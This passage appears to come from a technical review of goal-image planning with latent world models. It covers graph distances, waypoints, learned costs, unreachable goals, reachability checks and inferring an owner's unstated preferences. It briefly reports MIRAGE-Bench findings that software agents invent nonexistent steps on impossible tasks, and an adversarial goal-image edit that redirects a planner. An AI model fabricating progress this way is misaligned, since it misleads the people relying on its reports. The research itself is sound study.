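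1. They encode 5,000 random frames from the training recordings.
2. They link two frames if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours, and the length of the link is the latent distance between them.
3. They compute the shortest path between every pair of frames.
4. During planning, they attach the predicted state and the goal to their four nearest frames. The cost is the length of the shortest path from one to the other, or the plain distance if the two are already close neighbours.

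This needs a sample of frames that covers the route, but no retraining and no knowledge of actions or the order of the frames. The table shows success rates for the most distant goals in each task, which were 75 steps ahead in TwoRoom and 100 in the others.

| Task | Latent distance | Distance along the graph | Graph and exact predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 27% | 95% | 100% |
| Two-jointed arm | 81% | 100% | – |
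| Cube | 35% | 51% | 74% |
| Push-T | 13% | 28% | 36% |

The figures with exact predictions come from a smaller set of trials. Quadrupling the number of candidate plans raised success with plain distance by at most 3.2 points, so a larger search did not make up for the lack of the graph.

One bad link can create a false shortcut. Halving the number of frames gave the TwoRoom graph a single link through the wall, and success with distant goals fell by 22 points. The smaller graph differed in other ways too, so the link may not account for the whole drop.

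The weaker results on Cube and Push-T suggest a limit that would remain even if predictions were exact. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks much like one that is holding it, but only the second can lift the cube. If the encoder places the two scenes close together in latent space, a path through the graph can jump from one to the other. The links also work in both directions, so the graph can't represent a change that the agent can make but not undo.

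### Aiming at something nearer

A planner can also keep using plain latent distance if its target is close enough for that distance to work. LAGO uses language-predicted sub-goals as these nearby targets. Liu and colleagues instead take targets from old recordings. Their method finds a stretch that starts with a scene like the present one and ends with a scene like the goal. The planner aims for the frame five steps into that stretch, acts, and then searches the recordings again.

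The test used the same four tasks, with goals 100 to 150 steps ahead. A planner that looked five actions ahead succeeded in 9.2% of trials on average when it aimed at the final goal, and in 59.8% when it aimed at these waypoints. LeWorldModel's usual planner, which looks 25 actions ahead, succeeded in 26.6%. In all 89 successful Push-T runs with waypoints, the agent temporarily moved further from the goal.

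The method needs recordings of similar routes and, like LeWAM's policy, the number of steps to the goal, which a photograph doesn't give.

The recordings also account for much of the success. In another version, where the memory included the recorded actions, copying the actions from the best-matching recording without using the world model succeeded in 83% of trials. Using the world model to choose among recorded actions succeeded in 84%. The model helped more when the agent started from a slightly displaced position, where copying fell to 66% and choosing reached 72%.

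*Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* combines waypoints with a graph and doesn't need the number of steps. The graph links consecutive frames within each recording and similar frames from different recordings. The planner finds the shortest path to the goal and aims for a frame a few links along it. This raised LeWorldModel's success rate from 13% to 85% in a maze with goals 200 steps ahead, and from 5% to 71% on Push-T with goals 150 steps ahead.

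On Push-T, the path also had to stay within single recordings where possible, because a switch between recordings can require the block to jump to a new place without being pushed. Success rose from 30% to 71% when a switch counted as three times as long as an ordinary link.

Their measurements support the view that comparing whole scenes is informative only near the goal, whatever the encoder. In the maze, for pairs of neighbouring states six links from a goal, the state nearer the goal in the graph also had the smaller latent distance in only 59% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. As distance from the goal grew, raw pixels became uninformative about as quickly as V-JEPA 2's features.

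Nearby targets also reduced the harm from latent distance giving too much weight to the robot's arm. On Meta-World, a planner aiming 20 steps ahead along a demonstration solved 65 of 72 trials that it never solved when aiming at the final image. Matching the arm's next recorded pose tends to move the object as the demonstrator moved it. Alrasheed and colleagues similarly raised success from 30% to 76% by taking targets five steps ahead from an expert's run of the same trial. Both methods required an expert to do the task first.

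### Learning a better distance

Another approach is to train the encoder so that plain distance approximates the number of steps to the goal. Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, borrow this from reinforcement learning, where a value function estimates how well an agent can do from a given state. If $d(s, g)$ is the latent distance from state $s$ to goal $g$, they train the encoder on recorded steps from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ so that

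$$d(s_t, g) \approx 1 + \gamma\, d(s_{t+1}, g)$$

until the agent reaches the goal. The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. The loss penalises overestimates of the distance more than underestimates, so the result should reflect the quickest routes in the data. Because the recordings show which states follow which, the method can learn about walls from random movement.

Its best version raised success from 55% to 71% in a two-room task with small moves, from 89% to 96% with larger moves, and from 54% to 63% in unfamiliar mazes. These gains are modest, and the researchers say that distances between far-apart states are probably still inaccurate. Discounting is one reason. If $\gamma$ is 0.98, one extra step adds almost 1 to the distance near the goal but only about 0.13 when the goal is 100 steps away, a difference that training errors can easily hide. Also training the encoder to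 predict lowered success in the two-room task with small moves from 71% to 61%, so the best encoder for measuring progress may not be the best for prediction.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos avoid retraining the encoder. They pass the predicted state and the goal through a small network, called an adapter, before computing the distance between them. The agent first practises from positions near the goal, where the original distance is reliable, and then from positions further away. For an earlier frame $e$ and a later frame $l$ from a successful run, the adapter's loss is

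$$\max\{0,\ m + c(l, g) - c(e, g)\}$$

where $c$ is the adapted cost and $m$ is a small margin. The loss is zero only if the later frame costs less than the earlier one by at least $m$. Failed runs also supply some pairs, which the algorithm orders by comparing them with successful runs.

With the adapter, success rose from 54% to 98% in a two-room task and from 82% to 96% in a U-shaped maze. Mylonas and Spyropoulos also moved the wall and doorway to places the adapter had not been trained on. In these layouts, the original cost ordered 71.9% of pairs of positions correctly by route length and the adapted cost 85.8%, so the adapter had evidently learned something about walls and doorways in general.

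The two-room adapter needed 6,121 practice runs, a signal when the agent reached the goal, and a way to start the agent close to it. A simulator can easily provide all three. In a kitchen, someone would have to repeatedly set up nearly finished scenes and tell the robot when it had succeeded.

Learned costs don't always help. Alrasheed and colleagues tried scoring networks trained on demonstrations and found that plain latent distance controlled the robot at least as well. All the planning results for these fixes come from simulation, so it is unknown whether they would help on a physical robot.

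### The same picture, reached more reliably

These repairs change how the planner reaches the goal image, but the image is still the target. The kitchen photograph still includes the folded towel and doesn't show where the milk is. A robot that used to get stuck halfway through folding the towel might now finish folding it.

Counting steps also measures effort rather than importance. If putting a pan back in its pictured place takes eight steps and folding the towel takes twenty, each useful step on either task reduces the total by one. A robot with time for only twenty steps therefore has no reason to put the pan away first, even if the owner cares only about the pan.

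Waypoints add some information about how to reach the goal, as LAGO's demonstrations did in Kingdom, because they keep the robot near recorded routes. But those routes reflect the habits of the people who made the recordings, which may differ from the owner's.

An agent guided by an accurate step count would also avoid breaking some objects more reliably than one guided by latent distance. If the goal photograph shows a vase whole, the agent can't get back to that scene once the vase is broken, so it should take any detour to avoid breaking it. The graph built by You and colleagues couldn't represent this, because its links run both ways. Destrade and colleagues' best version used a distance that can differ by direction, so in principle it could represent damage that can't be undone.

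## Goals that are unreachable, impossible or unfamiliar

The kitchen photograph shows three apples, but someone has since eaten one. A person working from the photograph would mention the missing apple. The planners described so far can't report such a problem, because they always choose the action with the lowest cost, even when that cost is high.

### A goal behind a wall

Suppose a robot moves along a line towards a goal at position 10, but a wall blocks the way at position 7. The planning cost is the distance to the goal. Once the robot reaches the wall, it has the following options.

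| Attempted move | Resulting position | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to the left | 6 | 4 |
| None | 7 | 3 |
| 0.5 to the right | 7 | 3 |
| 1 to the right | 7 | 3 |

Every push to the right has the same cost as standing still. Almost every candidate that the cross-entropy method samples is either a push or a retreat, and retreats have a cost above 3. The lowest-cost candidates are therefore all pushes, and so is their mean. As a result, the robot presses against the wall, and does so again after each new camera frame.

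The remaining cost of 3 doesn't show that the robot has failed. The planner uses costs only to compare plans, and the robot would have the same cost at position 7 if there were no wall and it were about to reach the goal. Standing still doesn't prove that the goal is impossible either, because a planner can also get stuck on the way to a goal it could reach.

If the world model has never learned about the wall, it predicts that a push from 7 leads to 8. The next frame shows the robot still at 7, and the planner starts again from there without comparing the frame with the model's prediction. A separate monitor could compare the two and detect that the pushes have no effect. Simulated tests rarely need one, because the simulator checks for success and a step limit ends the attempt.

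Pursuing a goal that can't be fully matched also has advantages. The missing apple adds about the same amount to every plan's distance from the goal, so the robot can still clear the counter. A system that refused every such goal would reject most photographs taken the evening before. But the planner may put a tomato in the bowl if that brings the latent state closer to the goal than leaving the space empty.

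### Three ways for a goal to fail

| Kind of goal | Example in the kitchen | Cost of the best available result |
|---|---|---|
| A real scene that the robot can't reach from here | The photograph shows a vase that has since broken | Stays above zero |
| A picture that no scene here can match | Someone has edited in a fruit bowl that the owner doesn't have, or taken the photograph from another angle | Stays above zero, even if the owner is satisfied |
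| A reachable scene that the model never learned to represent | The photograph shows a kind of appliance missing from the training data | Unreliable, and possibly high at the goal itself |

*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes unreachable targets from impossible ones among those that an agent's own generative model generates. In the paper's test world, an agent collects a sword and a shield and can't drop either. Once it has the sword, any state in which it has no sword is possible but unreachable. An image of the grid with no agent in it is impossible because it matches no state.

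They also prove that a target covering a set of states is unreachable only if every state in the set is unreachable. This favours loosely specified goals. "Put some fruit in the bowl" is impossible only if there is no fruit, but a photograph of the filled bowl can't be matched if one of the apples it shows has been eaten. A planner that converts the request into a single latent goal can lose this advantage, and averaging several good outcomes can produce a target that matches no scene.

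There is little direct evidence about mismatched goal images. A limited search found no experiment that gave a JEPA planner a goal image with an object missing from the scene, or one taken from another camera angle, and left everything else unchanged. The closest result is in *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026), where Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues redirected an unchanged LeWorldModel planner with a barely visible edit to its goal image. They designed the edit to mislead the encoder, so an accidental mismatch may have a different effect. *Structured 4D Latent Predictive Model for Robot Planning* (2026) tests planning with the camera turned by 5 or 10 degrees and from a new viewpoint, but doesn't isolate a mismatch in the goal image.

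Goals given as coordinates avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on a camera or scanner. Oberweger and colleagues found that planning towards a target position was more robust than planning towards a scan of the goal when the scanner was noisier than in training. They also found that coordinates worked as well as a scan for goals outside the training range. But coordinates can still specify a position behind a wall.

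### A goal cell missing from the training data

A planner can fail even when the goal is easy to reach. In an appendix to *Dueling World Models*, Li and colleagues describe such a failure in FourRooms, a 13-by-13 grid. Each training episode ended as soon as the agent reached the goal cell, so none of the 200,000 recorded steps started there, and the encoder never learned to represent an agent standing on the goal.

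In every cell except the goal, a readout could recover the agent's position from the latent state to within about 0.005 cells. At the goal, it was off by 10.5 cells, most of the width of the grid. No predicted plan could end at the goal, and the success rate was 0.00. When the researchers let the agent walk through the goal cell during data collection, the success rate rose to 1.00 in every training run, for both versions of the model they tested.

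Their other measurements didn't reveal the problem, because none of them included the missing cell. One-step predictions, longer predictions and position readouts were all close to perfect before the change and stayed the same after it. Held-out recordings wouldn't have revealed it either, since they ended at the same point.

This is convincing evidence that an unfamiliar goal can cause complete failure, because a single change to the data fixed it. It doesn't show how common such failures are. The encoder was small and trained only on this grid. One pretrained on a million hours of video would probably fail less abruptly. The result still matters for recording robot demonstrations, because if every recording stops at the moment of success, the model may learn least about the finished scenes that people will later use as goals.

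The agent in FourRooms failed even though it could have reached the goal cell in a few steps. A system that took this failure as evidence of an unreachable goal would have been wrong, which complicates any attempt to make planners report impossible goals.

### Search finds the model's mistakes

A planner could instead fail while predicting success. It searches for the plan with the lowest predicted cost, but that cost may be low either because the plan is good or because the model's prediction is wrong. The more plans the planner tries, the more likely it is to find one with a wrong prediction.

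Suppose every candidate in the wall example really ends at the wall, with a true cost of 3, and the predicted costs have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Number of candidates | Average predicted cost of the cheapest | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 800 | About 1.4 | 3 |
| 8,000 | About 1.1 | 3 |

The longer search improves only the predicted result. Errors in an actual world model aren't independent, so the exact numbers won't apply, but the bias has the same direction whenever a planner selects plans by their predicted cost.

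Pham and Bera (2026) give an example from Push-T in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*. LeWorldModel gave an expert's recorded actions a latent cost of 4.75, and the cross-entropy method found a plan that looks better, with a cost of 4.40. But during the search, the plan moved further from the expert's actions, and its largest action grew to 2.32 times the expert's largest. This is a single example chosen to illustrate the problem, and a plan can differ from an expert's and still work, but it shows that the search can move towards actions for which the model has had little training.

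### Cost thresholds

The simplest remedy is to treat the goal as reached only when the cost falls below a threshold. *Recplan*, the planner in *Learning Visual Planning Models from Partially Observed Images* (2022), turns its predicted states back into images and stops searching when an image is close enough to the goal image. This gives the planner a test for when a plan is complete, but the model's mistakes can also produce a close match. In the example above, a threshold of 1.5 would usually reject a single plan that ends at the wall, but it would accept the lowest-cost plan of 800 more than half the time.

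Applying the threshold to the actual camera frame avoids this problem. With a threshold of 1 and a limit on the number of steps, the robot at the wall could report that it had failed, but not whether the goal was impossible or it needed more time.

A threshold also needs a distance that is small only when the job is done. In the earlier example, a misplaced cup gave a distance of 6 and a misplaced arm gave 60, although the owner cared only about the cup. Any threshold between those values would accept a misplaced cup and reject a correctly placed cup if the arm was out of position. A separate threshold for each object would be more useful, because the robot could report which object was still out of place. This would require a latent state that represents each object separately.

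### Estimating what is within reach

Another approach is to train a network to estimate whether the agent can reach a goal in the time available. *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies* (2019) used a learned value function this way to choose sub-goals that an agent could reach one after another. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a similar estimate to LeWorldModel, in a method called RC-aux.

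The network $R(z, z', h)$ estimates the probability that an agent can get from latent state $z$ to $z'$ within $h$ steps. It learns from pairs of frames. If one frame comes 20 steps after another in the same recording, the pair counts as reachable within 25 steps but not within 15. Frames from different recordings always count as unreachable.

During planning, the network checks each predicted state along a plan and asks whether the agent could reach the goal from there in the remaining steps. The highest of these estimates becomes the plan's reachability score $R$, which reduces the ordinary planning cost:

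$$C_{\text{RC}} = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2 \cdot \max(m,\ 1 - \lambda R)$$

The first factor is the usual terminal cost. In the second, $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1, and $m$ is a small floor that keeps the cost above zero.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.85. Plan A ends at a squared distance of 4 and has a reachability score of 0.9, so its cost falls to 0.94. Plan B ends at a squared distance of 3 but has a reachability score of 0.1, so its cost is about 2.7. The planner selects A, even though B's squared distance is smaller.

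| Version | Two rooms | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, with equal extra training | 84.8% | 52.8% |
| Trained to predict several steps ahead | 86.4% | 69.6% |
| Trained to estimate reachability | 92.4% | 60.0% |
| Trained to do both | 93.2% | 74.8% |
| Full method | 98.0% | 83.6% |

Using the score during planning added 4.8 points in the two-room task and 6.0 in the two-jointed arm task. Training the model to predict further ahead gave the largest single gain in the wall task, a navigation test with an obstacle. The full method made almost no difference on Push-T.

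These tests show that the score helps a planner reach goals, but in RC-aux it can't make the planner reject one. If every plan scores zero, the second factor in the formula is 1 for all of them, so the planner ranks them by distance alone. In the example, it would choose plan B, and the robot at the wall would keep pushing.

An engineer could program the robot to stop and report a problem whenever the highest score is very low, but the training labels make this risky. They mark a scene from another recording as unreachable even if the robot could get to it in two steps, so a low score may only mean that no single recording connects the two scenes. The target images in training also all show real scenes, so the network is never trained on images that nothing can match.

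Zhao and colleagues include such targets on purpose. Their evaluator learns the number of steps $D$ from state $s$ to target $g$ using the rule

$$D(s, g) \leftarrow 1 + D(s', g)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The value is zero once the agent reaches the target and infinite if the episode ends without reaching it. An agent never reaches an impossible target, so repeated updates keep raising the estimate. The network predicts a probability for each number of steps, and adding up the first ten, for instance, gives the chance of arriving within ten steps.

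Hindsight relabelling uses only goals that an agent has reached, so Zhao and colleagues also train the evaluator on the generator's own proposals, some of which are impossible. They report that agents with the evaluator followed far fewer plans based on impossible targets. They designed the evaluator to filter an agent's own sub-goals, but the same kind of check could in principle warn a person who supplies a bad goal photograph.

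A planner can also avoid proposing impossible sub-goals. Vis2Plan, the method in *Extracting Visual Plans from Unlabeled Videos via Symbolic Guidance* (2025), takes its sub-goal images from real recordings and checks that the agent can get from each to the next. This doesn't help if the person's final goal is impossible.

### Requiring two measures to agree

Pham and Bera try to make a misleadingly low cost harder to find. Their planner, LEAP, adds a second term to LeWorldModel's cost:

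$$E = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2D} \sum_{h=H-1}^{H} \lVert r(\hat z_h) - y_g \rVert^2$$

The readout $r$ turns a predicted latent state into a list of $D$ physical quantities, such as positions, and $y_g$ holds their values at the goal. The weight $\lambda$ is 10, and the sum covers the last two predicted steps. Neither term can be negative, so the total is low only if the latent states and the physical quantities both match those of the goal.

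LEAP also starts its search near a plan proposed by a network trained on recordings, adjusts that plan by gradient descent on the planning objective, and limits the size of each action. Across four simulated tasks, it succeeded in 94.8% of trials, compared with 77.5% for LeWorldModel's usual search.

Most of this gain probably came from the search. In a smaller test, the usual planner averaged 77.0%. LEAP's search averaged 91.0% with the original latent cost alone, and adding the second term raised this to 96.5%. The second term on its own gave only 52.0%.

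The method doesn't solve the problem of impossible goals. Both terms use the same predicted states, so a wrong prediction can satisfy both. Pham and Bera say that matching the two terms doesn't guarantee that a plan stays close to the training data. Earlier methods such as MOPO address this more directly by penalising predictions about which the model is uncertain. LEAP also needs the goal's physical quantities as numbers, which a photograph doesn't supply. Its algorithm rejects a plan only if no candidate has a finite score, so it wouldn't reject the plan that leaves the robot at the wall with a score of 3.

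### Systems that can decline

Some planners report failure. *Visual Robot Task Planning* (2018) describes a robot that predicts images of what its actions will lead to and uses a learned value function to judge whether each action will succeed. The robot found solutions for eight of ten planning tasks. In the other two, it predicted that every action would fail because an obstacle was too close. The value function had learned from both successful and failed trials, so someone had to label each trial as a success or a failure.

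Classical planners work with explicit conditions and can prove that no plan exists, which a planner that samples actions can't do because it can't rule out the plans it didn't try. The method in *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) finds the first sub-goal that a planner can't achieve, such as getting a rover to a particular square, and shows it to the user.

Stating a goal in words doesn't by itself enable an agent to recognize that the goal is impossible. The Grounded World Model ranks candidate motions by how well they match an instruction. If told to pick up a lemon when there is none, it would still choose the best match, perhaps picking up a banana. Agents built around a large language model have an advantage because they can ask a question instead of acting.

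In *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning*, Rana, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) built such a system, SG-CoT, for a simulated robot arm. A vision-language model first lists the objects on the table and how they relate to one another. A language model then looks up the parts of this list that the instruction mentions. If the instruction is to put a block in the purple bowl and the lookup finds no purple bowl, the system can tell the user and ask where to put the block instead.

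The researchers removed the target object in 100 trials. The table shows how often each system asked for clarification and, after the slash, how often it then completed the task.

| System | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SG-CoT | 96% / 86% | 90% / 80% |
| SG-CoT, given the whole list at once | 44% / 36% | 32% / 26% |
| Best earlier method | 81% / 48% | 67% / 52% |

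The drop in the middle row suggests that the lookups matter more than the language model's general knowledge. An empty search result is an explicit sign that something is missing, and the system is instructed to ask in that case. The test also included 100 clear scenes, but the published results don't include a separate figure for how often SG-CoT asked unnecessary questions in them. That figure matters because a robot that asked every time would detect every missing object, but it would also ask when nothing was unclear.

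Without this kind of support, language models often carry on with impossible tasks. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested models that operated websites and other software. It froze each task at a point where the available information showed that the goal was unachievable, for instance because the user wanted to fill in a field that didn't exist. In 35% to 65% of these cases, the models invented a way to continue, such as clicking a button that wasn't there.

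Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an unclear response in 41% of cases. If those responses earned half credit, as the published scores suggest, the model clearly recognised the problem in about 12% of cases and kept looking without progress in the other 47%, like the robot at the wall. In SG-CoT's trials, the same model asked about a missing object 96% of the time. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the contrast is consistent with the view that the system around the model matters a great deal.

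The percentages in *MIRAGE-Bench* are approximate, because another language model judged the responses and agreed with human judges only about 76% of the time. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. A language model can also learn from experience which goals are impossible. *MAGELLAN* (2025) describes an agent whose internal representation came to group impossible goals by the missing object, such as water for growing a plant.

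An agent could run a check like SG-CoT's before its latent planner starts. It would list the objects in the goal photograph, look for them in the room and ask the owner about the missing apple. The check wouldn't detect a wall or a photograph taken from the wrong angle.

It would also need to distinguish objects that are absent from objects that are hidden. In the kitchen, the robot can see neither the eaten apple nor milk behind a closed fridge door, so it would have to open the door before it could tell the owner that there was no milk. Rana and colleagues tested a related case in which two robots each saw part of a table and could ask each other about the rest. The pair succeeded in 75% of trials with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

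## What people leave unsaid, and whether a planner can recover it

A robot can check for milk by opening the fridge, but it can't tell by looking whether the kitchen's owner cares about the folded towel in her goal image. People rarely state such preferences because they expect a listener to use pragmatic inference, which means working out what someone means from what they chose to say, what they left out and the situation.

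In the classic account, *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice argued that speakers normally cooperate, giving the listener as much relevant information as the occasion needs and no more. In one of his examples, a stranded driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner. The remark would be pointless if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so the driver can conclude that it is probably open.

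### Reasoning about the words she didn't use

The rational speech act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, turns this idea into arithmetic. It has a literal listener $L_0$, a speaker $S$ who chooses words with that listener in mind, and a pragmatic listener $L_1$ who reasons about the speaker:

$$L_0(w \mid u) \propto t(u,w)\,P(w), \qquad S(u \mid w) \propto L_0(w \mid u)^{\alpha}, \qquad L_1(w \mid u) \propto S(u \mid w)\,P(w)$$

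Here $w$ is what the speaker wants, $u$ is what she says, and $t(u,w)$ is 1 if the words fit the wish and 0 if they don't. $P(w)$ is how likely the wish was before she spoke, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly she prefers the clearest wording.

Suppose a mug and a plate stand on the counter. The owner wants the robot to put away either the mug alone or both, and the two wishes are equally likely. She can say "put the mug away" or "put everything away". With $\alpha = 1$, the calculation goes as follows:

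1. "Put the mug away" fits both wishes, since the mug goes away in either case. A literal listener who hears it gives each wish a probability of 1/2. "Put everything away" fits only the wish for both.
2. An owner who wants only the mug put away has one suitable sentence. An owner who wants both put away has two, and a literal listener would understand her with probability 1/2 or 1. She therefore mentions only the mug 1/3 of the time.
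3. A pragmatic listener who hears "put the mug away" compares 1 with 1/3, and concludes with probability 3/4 that she wants the plate left alone.

If $\alpha$ is 4, the probability rises to 17/18. The owner never mentioned the plate, but her sentence is now evidence about it, because she could easily have included it. If the robot accepted only commands about one object at a time, she would say the same thing in both cases, and the probability would stay at 1/2.

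### What a camera doesn't select

A camera records everything in front of it, so the towel appears in the photograph whether or not the owner cares about it. Suppose the robot starts with a 20% probability that she cares. Suppose she would mention the towel in 60% of her spoken requests if she cared, and in 2% if she didn't.

| What the robot receives | Probability that the towel matters |
|---|---|
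| A request that mentions the towel | 88% |
| A request that doesn't mention it | 9% |
| A photograph that happens to include it | 20% |

Both spoken requests change the probability, but the photograph does not. A sketch would be more like speech, because the owner would have to decide whether to draw the towel. She does make some choices with a photograph, such as where to point the camera and which picture to send, and these can be evidence too.

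A planner that minimises distance to a latent goal ignores such evidence, because it treats the whole picture as a target. Taking verbal instructions literally causes the same kind of trouble. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of telling a robot not to go into the water. A robot that never moves has complied, but someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so.

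Jeon and colleagues propose a general way to interpret what people do. The robot treats a person's action as a choice $c^*$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$, and a grounding function $\psi$ links each option to robot behaviour. If $r$ is the reward function that describes what the person wants, the probability of her choice is

$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c^*)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}$$

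where $\xi$ is a course of robot behaviour and a larger $\beta$ means a more reliable chooser. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the choice to the reward. If someone switches it off, for example, the options were to switch it off or to do nothing. The robot can infer that she preferred stopping there to whatever it was about to do.

For instructions, they describe this as equivalent to the rational speech act model, although that model usually scores words by how well they inform a listener, not by expected reward. Their list of feedback types doesn't include goal images, and they don't claim that the formula fits every type. But the formula extends naturally to choosing a picture. The options are the photographs the owner could have sent, and each one corresponds to the robot producing the scene it shows.

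Suppose all her photographs show an equally tidy counter, and she sends one with the towel folded over the oven handle. If she cares about the towel, a photograph with it folded is worth 1 to her and one with it on the hook is worth 0. If she doesn't care, she picks at random. With $\beta = 2$ and the same 20% starting probability that she cares, the probability after we see the photograph depends on which others she could have sent.

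| Photographs she could have sent | Probability that the towel matters |
|---|---|
| Only this one | 20% |
| This one and one with the towel on the hook | 31% |
| This one and nine with the towel on the hook | 53% |

So a picture can be evidence of what matters to the owner, if the robot knows what else she could have sent. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot may guess wrongly when it can't see those options. If she just sent the latest photograph on her phone, a robot that assumes she chose it from ten will infer too much from the towel. Her decision to send a picture rather than describe the kitchen, which Jeon and colleagues call a meta-choice, may also be informative.

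The planner would also have to use these probabilities. It could minimise an average over the possible wishes, plus a charge for effort:

$$J(a) = \sum_k P(r_k \mid c^*)\, C_k(a) + \text{effort}(a)$$

where $C_k(a)$ is the cost of plan $a$ if wish $r_k$ is the true one. The effort term is necessary because, without it, even a 1% chance that the towel matters would be a reason to fold it. With it, the robot folds the towel only if that is likely enough to be worth the trouble. The gap therefore belongs partly to images, which usually involve fewer choices than sentences, and partly to planners that have no use for the choices a person did make.

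### Evidence in the room itself

The owner has also been making choices in her kitchen for years, and the robot can see the results before she gives it any goal. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses the state of a room as evidence of what people want. If a vase stands unbroken where people often walk, they have probably been avoiding it.

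Suppose the owner has crossed the room ten times, and half of the convenient routes go through the vase. The vase would almost certainly have survived if she cared about it, but would have survived with probability only $(1/2)^{10}$, or about one in a thousand, if she didn't. A vase in a corner that nobody crosses would have survived either way, so the robot can learn no more about what she wants from its condition than from the towel in a single photograph.

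Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), does this for whole histories. For each possible reward function $\theta$, it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end in the observed state $s_0$:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta)$$

RLSP finds the reward function that best explains the state, given a prior, and adds it to the reward for the stated task. Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with a penalty for any change in the scene and with relative reachability, which penalizes losing access to other states. The table shows which methods behaved as the person wanted in small grid worlds.

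| Situation | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the direct route | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apples to harvest, with no stated task | No | No | Yes |
| Toy train that needs a battery, not mentioned in the task | No | No | Yes |
| Vase far from the person's known route | Yes | Yes | No |

With the penalty for any change, the robot immediately stepped on the train, because a broken train stays where it is. Both penalties discouraged the robot from using up a battery, although the person wanted the train to run. RLSP instead inferred from the running train and the missing battery that she wanted the train to run. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, because the evidence barely distinguished between the two preferences. With RLSP, the robot broke the distant vase because the person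 wouldn't have touched it on her route. Without her starting position, the algorithm considered routes past the vase, and the robot avoided it.

The state of a room is better evidence of what to leave alone than of what to do. When Shah and colleagues set RLSP to assume that the person had been acting for longer than she really had, it still inferred most of what to avoid but became worse at harvesting apples. This is because picking only two apples in 100 steps suggests that she didn't want them much.

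RLSP needs a complete model of how the grid world behaves and hand-written features such as the number of broken vases. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced the features with a learned encoder and trained networks to simulate backwards from the observed state. Their work includes a useful comparison for goal images. A simpler method ignores the past and just rewards the agent for reaching states whose latent features resemble the observed one:

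$$r(s) = \frac{\phi(s_0)}{\lVert \phi(s_0) \rVert} \cdot \phi(s)$$

where $\phi$ is the encoder. Like a goal-image planner, this treats the observed state as a target. Both methods received a single state from an agent that already performed the task well, and the table shows the average score over three training runs.

| Task | Agent trained on the true reward | Simulating the past | Matching the state |
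|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 |
| Running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 |
| Running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 |
| Hopping, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 |

Matching the state did better on the running and hopping tasks. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a single state, which included the speed of every joint, specified running very well without any reasoning about the past. On the pendulum, the results for simulating the past have a standard error of 299, which would fit one successful run and two failures. Matching also failed in several of the grid worlds and on a harder skill, in which a simulated runner balances on its front leg. Simulating the past came fairly close on the balancing skill, as far as the researchers could judge from videos.

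A literal target can therefore work well when the state is distinctive enough. These experiments trained a policy in a simulator and did not use a latent planner, so they don't show how often a photograph of a kitchen would be distinctive enough.

Lindner and colleagues also point out that a room may be messy only because its owner is too busy to clean it. This seriously limits what a planner can infer from the room after breakfast. The owner has walked past the unfolded towel several times, which suggests that she doesn't care about it, but she has also walked past the dirty mug, which she wants washed. The model also treats the room as shaped by one person, so it would attribute her daughter's school bag to her.

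### Comparing several pictures

WorldDP compares the current scene with the goal image, but this comparison can't separate the towel from the mug because both have changed. To separate them, the robot would also need some idea of why each changed.

Several goal photographs would help more, because the robot could discount whatever varies among them, as Ebert and colleagues' classifier did. But in a small set, irrelevant features often match by chance. A feature that takes either of two positions at random will look the same in all of three photographs a quarter of the time, and in all of five one time in 16.

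Batra and colleagues suggest also letting an agent explore the environment in states other than the goal, so that it can tell important attributes from unimportant ones. Photographs of the untidy kitchen could serve the same purpose. The counter differs between the tidy and untidy photographs, but the wall looks the same in both, so the wall can't be what makes the kitchen tidy. The owner would still have to sort the photographs into the two groups, which is a way of telling the robot what she wants.

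### What people leave out of instructions

A spoken request avoids much of this work only if the robot can fill in what the owner leaves out. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured how much people leave out. They showed 50 people videos of a simulated robot doing 15 tasks and asked them to write how they would ask another person to do each task, which gave 750 instructions. Xu and Wu then checked whether each instruction included the action, the object and the destination for each step of the task.

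| Steps in the task | Average words | Details included | Details stated directly | Steps described separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 95% | 89% | 100% |
| 2 | 12.7 | 86% | 58% | 66% |
| 3 or more | 15.8 | 74% | 27% | 21% |

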